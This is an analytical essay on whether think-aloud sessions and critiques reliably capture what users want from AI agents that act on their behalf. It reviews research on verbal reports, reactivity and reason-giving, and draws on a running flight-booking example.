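# How reliable think-aloud and critique methods are for finding out what users want from AI agents

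## Think-aloud, critique and what it means for them to be reliable

Think-aloud and critique are methods for finding out what a person wants from a system by having them talk about it. In a think-aloud, the person reports their thoughts during a task or soon after it. In a critique, the person reviews what the system did and says what it should have done differently. Think-aloud began in cognitive psychology, and Clayton Lewis, then at IBM, brought it into software testing in the early 1980s. It is now routine there. Of the 197 professionals who answered a 2018 survey, *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry*, 169 used it in their usability tests.

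Designers now use both methods on delegated agents, meaning AI systems that take actions for a user with little step-by-step direction, such as booking travel or selling a used camera. What people say in these sessions goes into a specification, which is any record of the user's wants that the agent must follow, such as a prompt, a list of rules or a set of past choices. Elicitation is any procedure for getting this information from the user. But people forget what they thought and give neater reasons than they had, and a rule that sounds right in an interview may work badly on the next task.

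### A cheap flight with a long layover

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from London to Bangkok. The agent buys a £400 ticket with a 14-hour layover. Another flight that day cost £520 and had a two-hour layover. The traveller sees the 14-hour layover in the confirmation and complains. The complaint is reasonable, even though the agent followed the instruction.

*PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests chat assistants against simulated users, includes a very similar case. A simulated traveller asked for the cheapest flight from New York to Los Angeles that fitted their preferences, but didn't yet say what those were. In its first reply, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recorded a 280-dollar Southwest flight as its choice. The traveller objected because they wanted American Airlines and lounge access. The paper treats picking the cheapest plausible flight as a defensible reading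 of the request, and that flight was the best option on three of the 19 tasks.

Travellers may leave out something as important as the layover because flight preferences seem hard to put into instructions. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, on tasks that included planning a holiday. Many wanted to pick the flights themselves because their criteria (air miles, number of stops, time of day) depended on one another in ways they found hard to write out. One participant said of such omissions that the agent "doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it".

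### How each session would run

In a concurrent think-aloud, the person says what they are thinking while doing the task. The traveller first does an unrelated practice task to get used to talking, then types the request and keeps talking while the agent works. Under the classic rules, the researcher says almost nothing except to remind the traveller to keep talking when they go quiet. The traveller might say, "I just want it cheap. Okay, it's searching. Four hundred, that's good. One stop, fine," and then, at the confirmation, "Fourteen hours? No." An analyst working from this transcript would probably conclude that the agent should buy the lowest fare and show the length of any layover before paying. The transcript contains no maximum layover length, because the traveller never thought of one.

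Real sessions often depart from the classic rules. *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry* reports that 61% of those who used the method almost never held a practice session, 78% prompted participants with questions, and 33% asked outright for design recommendations. In the sessions that Shome and colleagues ran, the interviewer also occasionally asked participants what they thought was happening and what they expected next. Such questions are understandable when an agent works alone for minutes at a time, but they turn the session into a mixture of think-aloud and interview.

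In a retrospective think-aloud with replay, the traveller does the whole task in silence, then watches a recording of the screen while the researcher asks what they were thinking. Some researchers add a moving trace of where the person looked, as Hyrskykari, Ovaska and colleagues (2008) did in *Gaze Path Stimulation in Retrospective Think-Aloud*, which tested a car-sales website. Their participants said more than those in concurrent sessions, and more of what they said was about their thinking rather than their clicking. In the flight case, the researcher stops the replay where the traveller's eyes crossed the words "1 stop" and asks what they were thinking. The traveller answers, "I saw it, and I suppose I assumed an hour or two." The specification now includes that assumption, so the agent should buy the lowest fare among flights with ordinary connections, and ask first if the cheap ones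 all have long waits. But the recording can't show whether the traveller assumed this during the task or only when asked.

In a critique, the researcher gives the traveller a log of the case instead of a task. The log shows the request, the flights the agent found and the one it bought, and the researcher asks what should have been different. The traveller says, "It should never have picked that. Anyone would pay a bit more to avoid a night in an airport." When the researcher presses for a maximum layover, the traveller says four hours. The resulting specification is never to book a layover of more than four hours, and to pay extra if necessary. An agent can apply this rule more easily than either think-aloud specification. But the traveller came up with it after seeing the outcome, so it may reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more foreseeable once one knows it.

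Goyal, Chang and Terry (2024), in *Designing for Human-Agent Alignment*, ran critiques of this kind with ten people at a US technology company. Each participant read six transcripts of fictional negotiations in which their own agent did a poor job of selling a used camera, and said while reading what the agent should have done. They disagreed about basic things, such as whether the agent could go below the asking price. One called this "breaking the rules and unacceptable", while another was satisfied with it.

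### Four meanings of "reliable"

In psychological testing, a measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated. People who ask whether think-aloud is reliable usually want to know more than that. They may be asking whether a second session would give the same answer, whether the report is true, whether reporting changed anything, or whether a specification based on the report will work, and these questions can have different answers.

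There is some recent evidence on whether people give the same judgement twice, though it comes from ratings of chatbot answers and not from interviews. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to their own questions. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so in 34 of 46 comparisons where their original preference was strong and 17 of 29 where it was slight, though these numbers are small. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports some odder cases. One person gave the same neutral answer scores of 87 and 54, and another gave a reply that merely repeated the prompt scores of 47 and 1. These cases came from a search for inconsistent ratings, so they show that such ratings occur but not how often.

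Suppose a person leans one way on every pair and picks the favoured answer with probability p each time, independently. Two sessions then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and setting this equal to the 68% figure gives p = 0.8. So a specification that captured the person's leanings perfectly would still predict only about 80% of their individual choices. This calculation is rough because it ignores ties and treats all the pairs as equally hard, but it does mean that nobody should hold an elicitation method to a standard of 100%.

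Veridicality is how closely a report matches what the person actually thought. *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) distinguishes two ways a report can fall short: it can omit thoughts that occurred, and it can include thoughts that did not. In the study, 24 students solved four kinds of problem and reported their thoughts, sometimes while working and sometimes straight afterwards. When students reported afterwards with only their own answers in view, they made between 25% and 74% fewer statements than when they reported during the work, depending on the task, which suggests forgetting. But when they saw the original problem again, their reports on mental addition averaged 13.3 statements per problem, against 10.1 from students who talked while adding. Russo and colleagues suspected that people were reconstructing the extra steps from the problem in front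 of them rather than remembering them. Because there is no direct record of thought to check against, the study used the reports made during the work as an imperfect standard of comparison.

A replay like the one in the flight case helps people remember, but it also gives them material from which to build a plausible thought. Hyrskykari and colleagues therefore seem too quick to hold that, because the video supports memory, their kind of session raises no worries about whether people report what they actually thought. They do cite an earlier experiment in which replay-based accounts agreed well with eye-movement records and showed little sign of fabrication. But eye movements can confirm only that the traveller looked at "1 stop", not that they "assumed an hour or two".

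*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) gives the standard account of why some questions get less reliable answers than others. People can report what they attended to and still hold in memory. When asked about something they never attended to, they usually infer an answer, and it sounds just like a memory. Critiques are full of questions like this, including "Why didn't you mention layovers?" and "How much more would you have paid?", which is about a situation that never arose.

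Reactivity is a change in thought, behaviour or preference caused by the act of reporting. A traveller who has to say "one stop, fine" out loud may hear how careless it sounds and check the layover. The session then records more care than the traveller would take when booking at home. Ericsson and Simon tied the risk to the level of verbalisation, which is roughly the amount of extra processing needed to put a thought into words. Researchers can test for reactivity by comparing people who talk with people who do the same task in silence. A report can be veridical even when the session is reactive, for example if the traveller did think about the layover, but only because they were talking.

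Predictive validity is how well a specification forecasts later choices or satisfaction on new tasks. These need separate measures, because a traveller may regret a flight they picked or be happy with one they would not have picked. The match rate is the share of a person's later choices that an agent working from the specification predicts correctly. Satisfaction is what the person thinks of the agent's work once it is done.

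### Passing one test and failing another

A think-aloud report can be accurate and repeatable but still useless as a rule for later tasks. Suppose a traveller thinks "I'd like to be there by dinner" while the agent searches, and says so. Saying it doesn't alter the thought, and the traveller would give the same answer if asked about the same trip a week later. But the reason is that a friend in Bangkok is cooking that evening. If the analyst writes down "arrive before seven", the agent will pay extra on every later trip to meet a deadline that no longer exists.

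Conversely, a false report can lead to a useful rule. Suppose the traveller says in the critique, "I was counting on a short stop", but had never thought about the length of the stop. The report is then wrong about what they were thinking, but the four-hour rule drawn from it may still suit them on the next ten trips.

Or the traveller may say in every session that price is all that matters, then choose the £520 flight when booking alone. The answer is consistent, but it conflicts with the traveller's enacted preferences, the ones their choices show. Reactivity need not be harmful either. If talking made the traveller consider layovers for the first time, the specification misdescribes what they wanted before the session but may serve them better afterwards.

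Which test matters depends on what the report is for. A psychologist studying how people choose flights needs veridical reports. A designer mainly needs predictive validity, but repetition, veridicality and reactivity also matter because they help explain why a specification failed.

### From a thought to a satisfied user

The path from the traveller's head to the traveller's opinion of the agent has five stages:

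thought → report → specification → agent behaviour → satisfaction

Reactivity occurs at the first stage, when talking changes the thought. Participants may also not have formed a thought at all. All ten participants in Goyal and colleagues' sessions said they found it hard to imagine in advance the situations their agent might face.

People can forget or fabricate their thoughts when they report them, so the wording of questions matters. Ericsson and Simon point out that a "yes" to a direct question about whether someone used a particular step is weaker evidence than an unprompted mention of it, because people can say yes without consulting their memory. For example, almost any traveller will agree that layovers matter if a researcher asks.

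The step from what users say to a specification of what they want deserves more attention. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) studied it with a flight-booking game. One player received a hidden set of preferences over eight features of a flight, such as price and carrier, and described the flight they wanted to a second player, who had to book it. A remark like "I'd like the JetBlue flight" identifies which ticket to buy today, but not how much the speaker cares about JetBlue in general or what they would give up for it. Even players who tried to describe all their preferences left the trade-offs unclear. The paper's model, which treated each remark as evidence about lasting preferences as well as an instruction for the moment, was 12% more accurate in relative terms than models that treated it only as an instruction.

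Their game scores a flight by a weighted sum of its features, and the same device shows how little the traveller's complaint pins down. Count only price and layover, and let w be what an hour of waiting costs the traveller in pounds. Preferring the £520 flight to the £400 one means that

520 + 2w < 400 + 14w,

so w is more than 10. It could be £11 an hour or £100. The rule "never more than four hours" goes much further, since it tells the agent to pay any price at all to avoid a fifth hour. Say w is really £15, and on some later trip the two-hour connection costs £900 more than the 14-hour one. Twelve hours of waiting are worth £180 to this traveller, who would rather wait. The agent, following the rule, spends the £900.

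The agent may also fail to follow its specification, which even a good interview can't prevent. The sales agents that Goyal and colleagues simulated had price limits in their prompts but sometimes agreed to sell just below them.

An agent can have plenty of true information about a user and still produce work the user does not like. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, one answer in each pair drew on the participant's own stored preferences and recent events, and the other did not. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the plain one 41.9%, with the rest ties. With instructions to use the personal material wherever possible, they preferred the personalised answer 34.6% of the time and the plain one 49.3%. Either the models used the information badly or it had little to do with what people wanted from that particular answer, and the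 comparison cannot show which.

Satisfaction scores have errors of their own because they are also self-reports. In Shome and colleagues' study, participants gave the two agents average usability scores of 78.0 and 88.8 out of 100 on the holiday task, although 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error at some point in the study. None had used such agents before, so novelty may explain some of their goodwill.

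Errors at different stages can also cancel out. If the specification wrongly says "buy the lowest fare", but the agent disobeys it and books the £520 flight, the traveller is content. A designer has to check each stage separately to find the faulty one, and the repair depends on which stage it is. Adding a rule about layovers won't help if the agent ignores the rules it already has.

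## Whether thinking aloud changes what people do

Reactivity is the change that reporting itself causes. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, call it positive if reporting makes people do better and negative if it makes them do worse. Most of the evidence comes from puzzles, sums and reasoning tests, which have right answers, whereas choosing a flight usually has no right answer.

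### Three levels of verbalisation

Ericsson and Simon divide spoken reports into three levels, according to what must happen between having a thought and saying it. They assume that a person can attend to only a few items at once, and that talking does little harm as long as it draws only on those items.

At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person says it. The traveller reads the fare, thinks "four hundred", and says "four hundred".

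At Level 2, the person has to put into words a thought that is in another form, such as an image. The traveller pictures the route on a map and says, "That goes a long way round." Finding the words may slow the traveller down, but Ericsson and Simon did not expect it to change the course of the thinking.

At Level 3, the person has to think further before they can answer. A researcher asks why the traveller likes the £400 flight, and the traveller says, "Because I care more about money than time." They may never have compared the two until they were asked, and the comparison is still fresh in their mind when the 14-hour layover appears on the screen. Ericsson and Simon also count instructions to report only certain kinds of thought as Level 3, because the person has to keep checking their thoughts against the instruction. Their example is a study in which drivers called out every hazard they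 noticed. Telling the traveller to "mention anything about the flight that bothers you" would have the same problem.

Only Level 3 brings new information into attention. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998), Ericsson and Simon argue that people who explain themselves to a listener also drift towards orderly methods, because those are easier to describe. Plain thinking aloud sounds much rougher, as when someone multiplying 24 by 36 says "carry the 2" and "one forty four". An analyst can use this difference as a rough check on a transcript. "One stop, fine" sounds like thinking aloud, while "I tend to prioritise cost when I'm travelling alone" sounds like an explanation, even if nobody asked for one.

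Questions can also work as hints. Ericsson and Simon warn that asking for a particular kind of information may suggest to people which parts of the task matter, and that people may change how they work to have an answer ready next time. If a researcher asks about the layover on one flight, the traveller will probably check the layover on the next flight too.

### What 94 studies found

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in all, that compared people who talked during a task with people who did the same task silently. For plain thinking aloud, the correlation between talking and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent groups. Every kind of reporting tended to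 make tasks take longer. Ericsson was testing his own theory, but the results match what he and Simon predicted in 1980, when they had only a handful of experiments on plain thinking aloud.

A correlation of −0.03 is small. If the two groups are the same size and half of all participants solve a problem, it means that 48.5% of the talkers solve it, against 51.5% of the others. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, report that this comparison covers 47 studies and 1,995 participants. Treating the participants as one sample gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.07 to +0.01. The true interval must be wider because the studies used different tasks, but a large average effect looks unlikely.

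Hertzum and Holmegaard also state that in the 27 studies where people explained themselves, explaining accounted for an average of 24% of the variation in performance. This figure may well be a mistake. The abstract of the meta-analysis gives the think-aloud effect as a correlation. If the effect of explaining was also a correlation, of 0.24, then the share of variation is its square, about 6%. In the example above, a correlation of 0.24 means that 62% of the explainers solve the problem, against 38% of the silent group. For explaining to account for 24% of the variation, the correlation would have to be about 0.49, and the split would be roughly 74% to 26%. The smaller figure seems more plausible because the larger one implies a lot of improvement from giving reasons, but the abstract gives no number for explanation to check this against.

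Either way, the improvement can mislead a designer. If explaining makes people more careful, they will be more careful in the session than when they book a flight later, on the train home. The designer may conclude that users notice long layovers without help, and leave out a warning they need.

### Tasks where talking made a difference

Opposite effects can also average out to near zero. Double and Birney describe an experiment with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete visual patterns. Older adults who thought aloud gained an average of 11 IQ points, although the researchers had not asked for explanations. Younger adults showed no such gain, and talking made no difference on three other tasks. The researchers suspected that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but found no evidence for this.

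In another experiment, students who thought aloud solved 41% of items taken from the same test, while students who worked in silence solved 54%. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010) reported this in *Verbalization and problem solving*. They wanted to explain why Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, had found that talking interfered with insight problems, which people can solve only by dropping their first way of looking at them. Gilhooly and colleagues suspected that talking interfered because many of these problems were spatial, so people had to turn shapes into words.

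Researchers gave 80 students 32 problems, with four minutes for each, and had half the students think aloud. One spatial problem was to cut a round cake into eight equal pieces with three straight cuts. One verbal problem was to work out from four suspects' statements who had committed a crime. The results exclude six problems that proved too easy or too hard. On spatial insight problems, the silent students solved 49% and those thinking aloud solved 42%. On other spatial problems, the figures were 41% and 35%. Thinking aloud made almost no difference on verbal insight problems (65% silent, 64% aloud), and students who did it scored higher on other verbal problems (61% against 54%). The effect of thinking aloud therefore depended on whether a problem was spatial or verbal, rather than on whether it needed insight.

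The result is suggestive but calls for caution. The paper says the talkers did worse on 14 of the 16 spatial problems, but its own table of solution rates shows this for only 12, with one tie. Only three of the 32 problems individually showed a significant drop, and two of those were verbal. The procedure also lists a prompt telling students who went quiet to "explain what you are thinking and why". If the talkers heard it, some of them were explaining their thinking, and the experiment wasn't a clean test of Level 2. A recent student thesis, Nkenguruke (2026), *The impact of different verbalization protocols on insight problem solving*, compared silence, thinking aloud and explaining, and found no significant change in solution rates. But it had only 28 participants, too few to rule out a drop of six or seven percentage points.

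If the spatial penalty is real, it matters more for an agent that makes slides than for one that books travel, because fares and numbers of stops are already in words and figures. Some participants in Shome and colleagues' study wanted to edit an agent's slides directly because they thought explaining the problems to the agent would be too hard. Describing a layout could also make it harder to judge, though nobody in that study worked in silence for comparison.

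Thinking aloud can make people worse at a task even when all the information is in front of them. In *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task* (Ali and Peebles, 2013), 60 students each interpreted six line graphs. One group of 15 studied each graph in silence and then said what it meant. The other three groups talked while they studied it, and the silent group interpreted more graphs correctly. Students in one of the talking groups were left alone in the room and did little better than those with an experimenter beside them, so being watched probably wasn't the cause. Another group thought aloud and then gave a summary, which didn't help much either.

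Ali and Peebles call their results definitive, which is too strong for groups of 15. The results could also have arisen because the silent students could discard a bad idea before anyone heard it, while the talkers' bad ideas were recorded. The scoring partly allowed for this by counting a trial as correct if the student later corrected the error. Still, this may be the more worrying of the two experiments for designers, because checking a table of flights compiled by an agent is more like reading a graph than cutting up a cake.

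### Interruptions

Agents interrupt people to ask for a password, a choice between two hotels or permission to pay. Most usability tests give people one task at a time, so they provide little evidence about how thinking aloud affects people who are interrupted. Hertzum and Holmegaard designed an experiment to study this effect.

The study's 32 participants each played 24 games similar to Mastermind, with eight guesses to find a four-digit code and feedback after each guess. Half of them followed the classic think-aloud rules while playing, and the rest simply played. In three-quarters of the games, a sound, a white square on the screen, or both signalled an interruption every 15 to 25 seconds. The player had five seconds to click on a bar, and then had to match a figure by shape or colour before returning to the code. Half of all games had a limit of 25 seconds per guess.

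| Signal | Solved, control group | Solved, thinking aloud | Time, control group | Time, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 50% | 63% | 74 s | 108 s |
| Sound | 55% | 52% | 97 s | 106 s |
| White square | 39% | 63% | 83 s | 106 s |
| Sound and square | 52% | 51% | 91 s | 92 s |

The times are averages for solved games only. Across all games, talking had no significant effect on how many codes people broke or how long they took. But the effect varied with the kind of interruption, and with the white square the talkers solved far more games. Talkers also took longer to deal with each interruption, 3.71 seconds compared with 3.38. The time limit did not change the effect of talking, and the two groups rated the mental workload about the same.

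Hertzum and Holmegaard conclude that thinking aloud is reactive when there are interruptions, but the pattern is hard to explain. They consider whether talking and listening for a sound compete for the same capacity. That would explain worse performance with sounds, but not why a white square should help people who talk. The big gap with the square comes partly from the control group, which did much worse with the square than with anything else. With 16 people in each group and many measures, this could easily be chance. The slower responses are easier to believe because they fit the general finding that talking slows people down.

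Little of this applies directly to agents. A third of a second hardly matters to someone deciding whether to pay £400, and the interruptions in the experiment were unlike most questions from an agent. They came several times a minute, had nothing to do with the code, and disappeared if the player ignored them for five seconds. An agent may work for several minutes before asking a question, which is usually about the task, and it will often wait for the answer.

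Thinking aloud could matter more if the agent doesn't wait for the user. Suppose the agent shows the traveller its chosen flight for ten seconds and then books it unless they object. The traveller needs eight seconds to spot the 14-hour layover and press stop when silent, but eleven when talking, so thinking aloud leaves them with that flight. Hertzum and Holmegaard suggest that a time limit makes thinking aloud reactive only in cases like this, where people have enough time if they are silent but too little if they talk. They think such cases are rare, which would explain why neither their experiment nor the meta-analysis found that time limits mattered. But a designer deciding how long a confirmation should stay on the screen is working in just that range, and shouldn't take the timing from a think-aloud session.

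The session may also remove the interruption. At home, the traveller might answer email while the agent searches, so the agent's question would interrupt that work. In a think-aloud, they have nothing to do but watch the agent and talk about it. Hertzum and Holmegaard recommend considering a retrospective session with a video when interruptions matter. This keeps the task natural, but it takes about twice as long, and people may reconstruct thoughts they never had.

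### How researchers question people who use agents

Asking people questions during a task also interrupts them. In their first experiment, Schooler and colleagues stopped people partway through insight problems and asked them to describe their strategies. They then solved fewer problems than people who spent the break on an unrelated activity. The meta-analysis found that describing and explaining improved performance on average, so whether it helps or hurts evidently depends on the task and on how the researcher asks.

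Besides asking what was happening and what would come next, Shome and colleagues' interviewer asked participants how they judged the agent's progress. The paper presents these questions as consistent with the think-aloud protocol, but by Ericsson and Simon's definitions the answers are mostly Level 3. A participant may already have an expectation in mind and just say it, but someone half-watching a log scroll past will have to come up with one. Judging progress takes even more work, because participants have to compare what the agent has done with what they think it should have done by then. The published script also has no practice task to get people used to plain thinking aloud.

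These questions were especially important when an agent got stuck, because the researchers wanted to know how people understand failures. But the participants whose agents failed probably got the most prompting, and the researchers did not code those sessions differently. If those participants seemed unusually thoughtful about recovering from errors, either the failure or the interviewer's prompting could be the reason.

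Reactivity weakens some of the study's findings more than others. Many participants failed to notice that Operator had run into an error, even though an interviewer kept asking them what was going on. People at home, with nobody asking, would presumably miss such errors at least as often, so reactivity does little to weaken this finding. The finding that some people wanted regular progress updates is less secure, because the interviewer had repeatedly drawn their attention to the agent's progress and they may care less about it when they are alone.

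The usability scores have a similar problem. According to the script, participants filled in the questionnaire after doing the task and answering open questions, such as whether anything had surprised them, so they were rating an agent they had just discussed. This might have raised or lowered the scores, and there is no way to tell which without a group that used the agents without talking. Shome and colleagues explain that they left out a comparison with people who did the tasks without an agent because they were studying the problems of delegation, but that comparison wouldn't have measured reactivity.

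Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, took more precautions. They watched 19 professional developers use Cursor Agent, an AI system that edits and runs code, on 33 open issues in software projects the developers had already contributed to. They told the developers to think aloud and to concentrate on fixing the issue rather than assessing the AI. Because the participants were talking, the researchers did not analyse how long any activity took. They also avoided total counts, which a few people repeating an action many times could distort. Instead they looked at whether and in what order actions occurred, for example whether a developer checked the agent's changes after a given prompt.

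This deals with the best-established effect of thinking aloud, which is that it takes time, but not with the possibility that talking changes what people do. A developer who would have clicked "accept" when working alone may read the list of changes because they have to say something while looking at it. Kumar and colleagues also found that developers who worked through an issue in steps succeeded more often than those who handed it over all at once. This comparison is safer because everyone in it was talking, so it would mislead only if talking helped one way of working more than the other.

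### Why the same performance can hide different preferences

A person's preferences can change while their performance, meaning how well they get the right answer, stays the same. The traveller in the earlier example should take the £520 flight only if avoiding an hour of waiting is worth more than £10 to them. Suppose it is worth £8 when they book in silence and £12 when they talk, because saying "fourteen hours" makes the wait sound worse. They will buy the £400 flight in silence and the £520 flight while talking, and both choices will be right given how much they value avoiding the wait at the time.

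If the same traveller took a test with a right answer, such as choosing between two £400 flights when one has a shorter layover, they would pick the shorter layover whether they valued their time at £8 or £12 an hour. A study that measured only performance would therefore find no reactivity. But an agent that learned from the talking session would still buy flights that the traveller wouldn't have bought alone.

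Asking for reasons could shift this value further, as it shifted people's preferences in Wilson and Schooler's experiment with jams. Hertzum and Holmegaard warn that people may look for the option with the best reasons instead of the best option. "It's the cheapest" is easier to put into words than how dreary an airport feels at three in the morning.

Changes are even harder to detect when they go in opposite directions for different people. In one of Double and Birney's experiments, people rated their confidence while doing a reasoning test. The ratings helped people who were already confident in their reasoning and hurt people who weren't. In later experiments, the effect was weaker when the question used "likely" instead of "confident". These people were rating their own answers, not an agent's work, but something similar could happen when an interviewer asks how well the agent is doing.

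Suppose 100 travellers choose between the two flights in silence, and 50 take the cheap one. If they had talked, 20 of those 50 would have switched to the faster flight, and 20 of the other 50 would have switched to the cheap one. The totals would still be 50 and 50, so comparing a silent group with a talking group would show no effect. But an agent that relied on what each traveller chose while talking would be wrong about what 40 of them choose in silence.

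To find such changes, researchers would have to follow the same people over time. Each person could choose in silence and face the same choice a week later, with half of them thinking aloud the second time. Some people will change their minds anyway. In the chatbot comparisons described earlier, 32% of judgements changed after three days. If thinking aloud raised that to 42%, an experiment with one repeated choice per person would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. More choices per person would reduce this number, but the experiments on puzzles, graphs and codes described here had 15 to 40 people per group.

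## Whether giving reasons changes or invents preferences

An interviewer who watches a traveller pick a flight will usually want to know why, but the answer is a different kind of statement from most of what people say while thinking aloud. "I'm looking at the price" reports a thought. "I'd take the £520 one" reports a preference, which a designer can check against what the traveller books next time. "I'd take it because I hate waiting in airports" is a claim about what caused the preference. The traveller can be right about the thought and the preference but wrong about the cause, for example if they took the flight mainly because it was at the top of the list.

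Explanations are Level 3 reports in Ericsson and Simon's scheme. Travellers who give them may persuade themselves to choose a flight they won't like.

### The argument against asking why

The argument has four premises:

1. When an interviewer asks for reasons, people look for ones that are easy to put into words.
2. Those reasons shift the preference.
3. The shifted preference goes into the specification.
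4. It predicts the person's later satisfaction worse than the original preference would have done.

The argument holds only if all of these premises are true. For instance, if the reasons that are easy to say are also the real ones, saying them should not change people's preferences. Experiments with stockings, jams and posters bear on most of the argument, but none of them involved an AI agent.

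### Where people find their reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the classic evidence that people misjudge the causes of their choices. In one study, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality, and why. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned its position. When asked directly whether position had mattered, almost all of them said no.

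In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Memorising the pairs raised the share who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked about the word pairs, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. But for some words nobody reported an effect, and for others many more students reported one than the pairs could have influenced.

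People also reported influences that did not exist. 152 students read an extract from a John Updike novel, some with a description of a baby's messy crib and others without it. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the extract, but 86% of those who had read it thought it had increased the impact. Students whose extract left it out predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves using general theories about what causes what, which an outsider could also use.

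These studies cannot show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected mistakes. They also admit that the hidden influence was often only one cause among several. If 10% of students would have named Tide anyway, about half of those who named it after seeing the word pair would have done so without the hint, and "my mother uses it" may have been a good explanation for them.

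The stocking study has drawn the most criticism. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the shoppers probably compared the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair if it was no worse than the last. With identical stockings, this rule always selects the right-most pair. A shopper who followed it was judging quality, and was right to say so. A commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review adds that identical stockings gave shoppers no good reason to choose one pair over another, so the study resembles a test of colour vision in dim light. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding, which people may be able to observe, with the psychological causes of that process. Sher and Winkielman (2014), however, reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences.

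The criticism is a good defence of the shoppers, but it doesn't help a designer much. Suppose the traveller uses the same rule to compare a list of similar flights and chooses the last one, which happens to be with Qatar Airways. They explain that it seemed the best airline. That may be a true account of the comparison, but if "prefers Qatar Airways" is then added to the specification, an effect of the list's order has been recorded as a preference.

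Still, people's explanations of their own responses contain information that an outsider could not guess. Newell and Shanks cite several later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did.

People will even explain choices they did not make, an effect Johansson and colleagues (2005) called choice blindness. The researchers asked participants which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then sometimes secretly gave them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. Many participants did not notice the switch and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

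The same research group wondered whether faces were a special case, since people may take in a face as a whole and struggle to say what has changed. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) set up a tasting stall in a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams or two teas, chose one, and were asked to taste it again and explain their choice. Before the second tasting, the researchers secretly switched the contents (for jam, by turning the jar upside down). Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches.

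Choice blindness shows that a fluent explanation does not prove that the person made the choice, or made it for the reason given. Explanations of real choices may still be more informative, and someone who barely preferred one jam has little reason to notice a switch. Hall and colleagues accept that consumer surveys based on introspection have some validity. The practical danger for designers is that if a log wrongly lists the evening flight as a traveller's choice, the traveller may explain why evening flights are good.

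None of this shows that people prefer reasons that are easy to say. The best evidence for that comes from Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*. They showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones. About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while a control group wrote about their degree subject and career plans.

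The control group greatly preferred the paintings. But students who gave reasons wrote an average of 1.95 points in favour of each humorous poster and 0.92 against, compared with 1.59 in favour of each painting and 1.20 against. Wilson and colleagues infer that the appeal of a cat poster is easier to describe than that of a Monet. This is plausible, but they did not separately measure how easy each feature was to describe, which they could have done by asking another group to rate it.

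### From the reasons to a new preference

After writing, all the students rated the posters from 1 to 9. The Monet averaged 7.48 in the control group and 6.59 among those who had given reasons. A cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon averaged 3.88 in the control group and 6.17 in the reasons group. Students were randomly assigned to the groups, so giving reasons probably caused these differences. Each student's ratings also closely matched her reasons, with an average correlation of 0.93.

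The better-known version of this experiment used strawberry jam. In Wilson and Schooler (1991), *Thinking too much*, 49 students tasted five jams that trained experts had already ranked for quality. Some then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about an unrelated decision. The correlation between the students' preferences and the experts' ranking was 0.55 for those who gave no reasons and 0.11 for those who did. Newell and Shanks discuss these results in an MIT Press Reader extract from a later book, *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*.

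A student who ranks the five jams as the experts do, except for swapping the first and third, has a rank correlation of 0.6 with them and puts seven of the ten pairs in the same order. Swapping the first and fourth instead gives a correlation of 0.1 and five pairs in the same order, the average expected by chance.

The drop is large, but Newell and Shanks give several grounds for caution. Most of the students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have based their reasons on whatever they could remember. In an early version, five people gave reasons straight after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, though five is too few to rely on. Students may also have matched their ratings to their reasons because they thought the researchers would check.

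The poster experiment deals with some of this. The posters stayed in view, the students believed nobody would read their reasons, which the experimenter threw away, and they put their ratings in a covered box. A traveller who explains a choice aloud to an interviewer will probably feel more pressure to be consistent than these students did.

Another objection, which Wilson and colleagues later raised, is that students need not like the jam that experts like. It applies equally to Wilson and Schooler's other experiment, in which 243 students chose college courses and the expert opinion came from student evaluations of those courses. But in that experiment, some students gave reasons, while others rated every feature of every course. Both groups moved away from expert opinion, and rating all the features also made people distinguish less between the options. So a designer can't solve the problem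 by replacing "why?" with a form that asks how much the traveller cares about price, stops, legroom, meals and ten other features.

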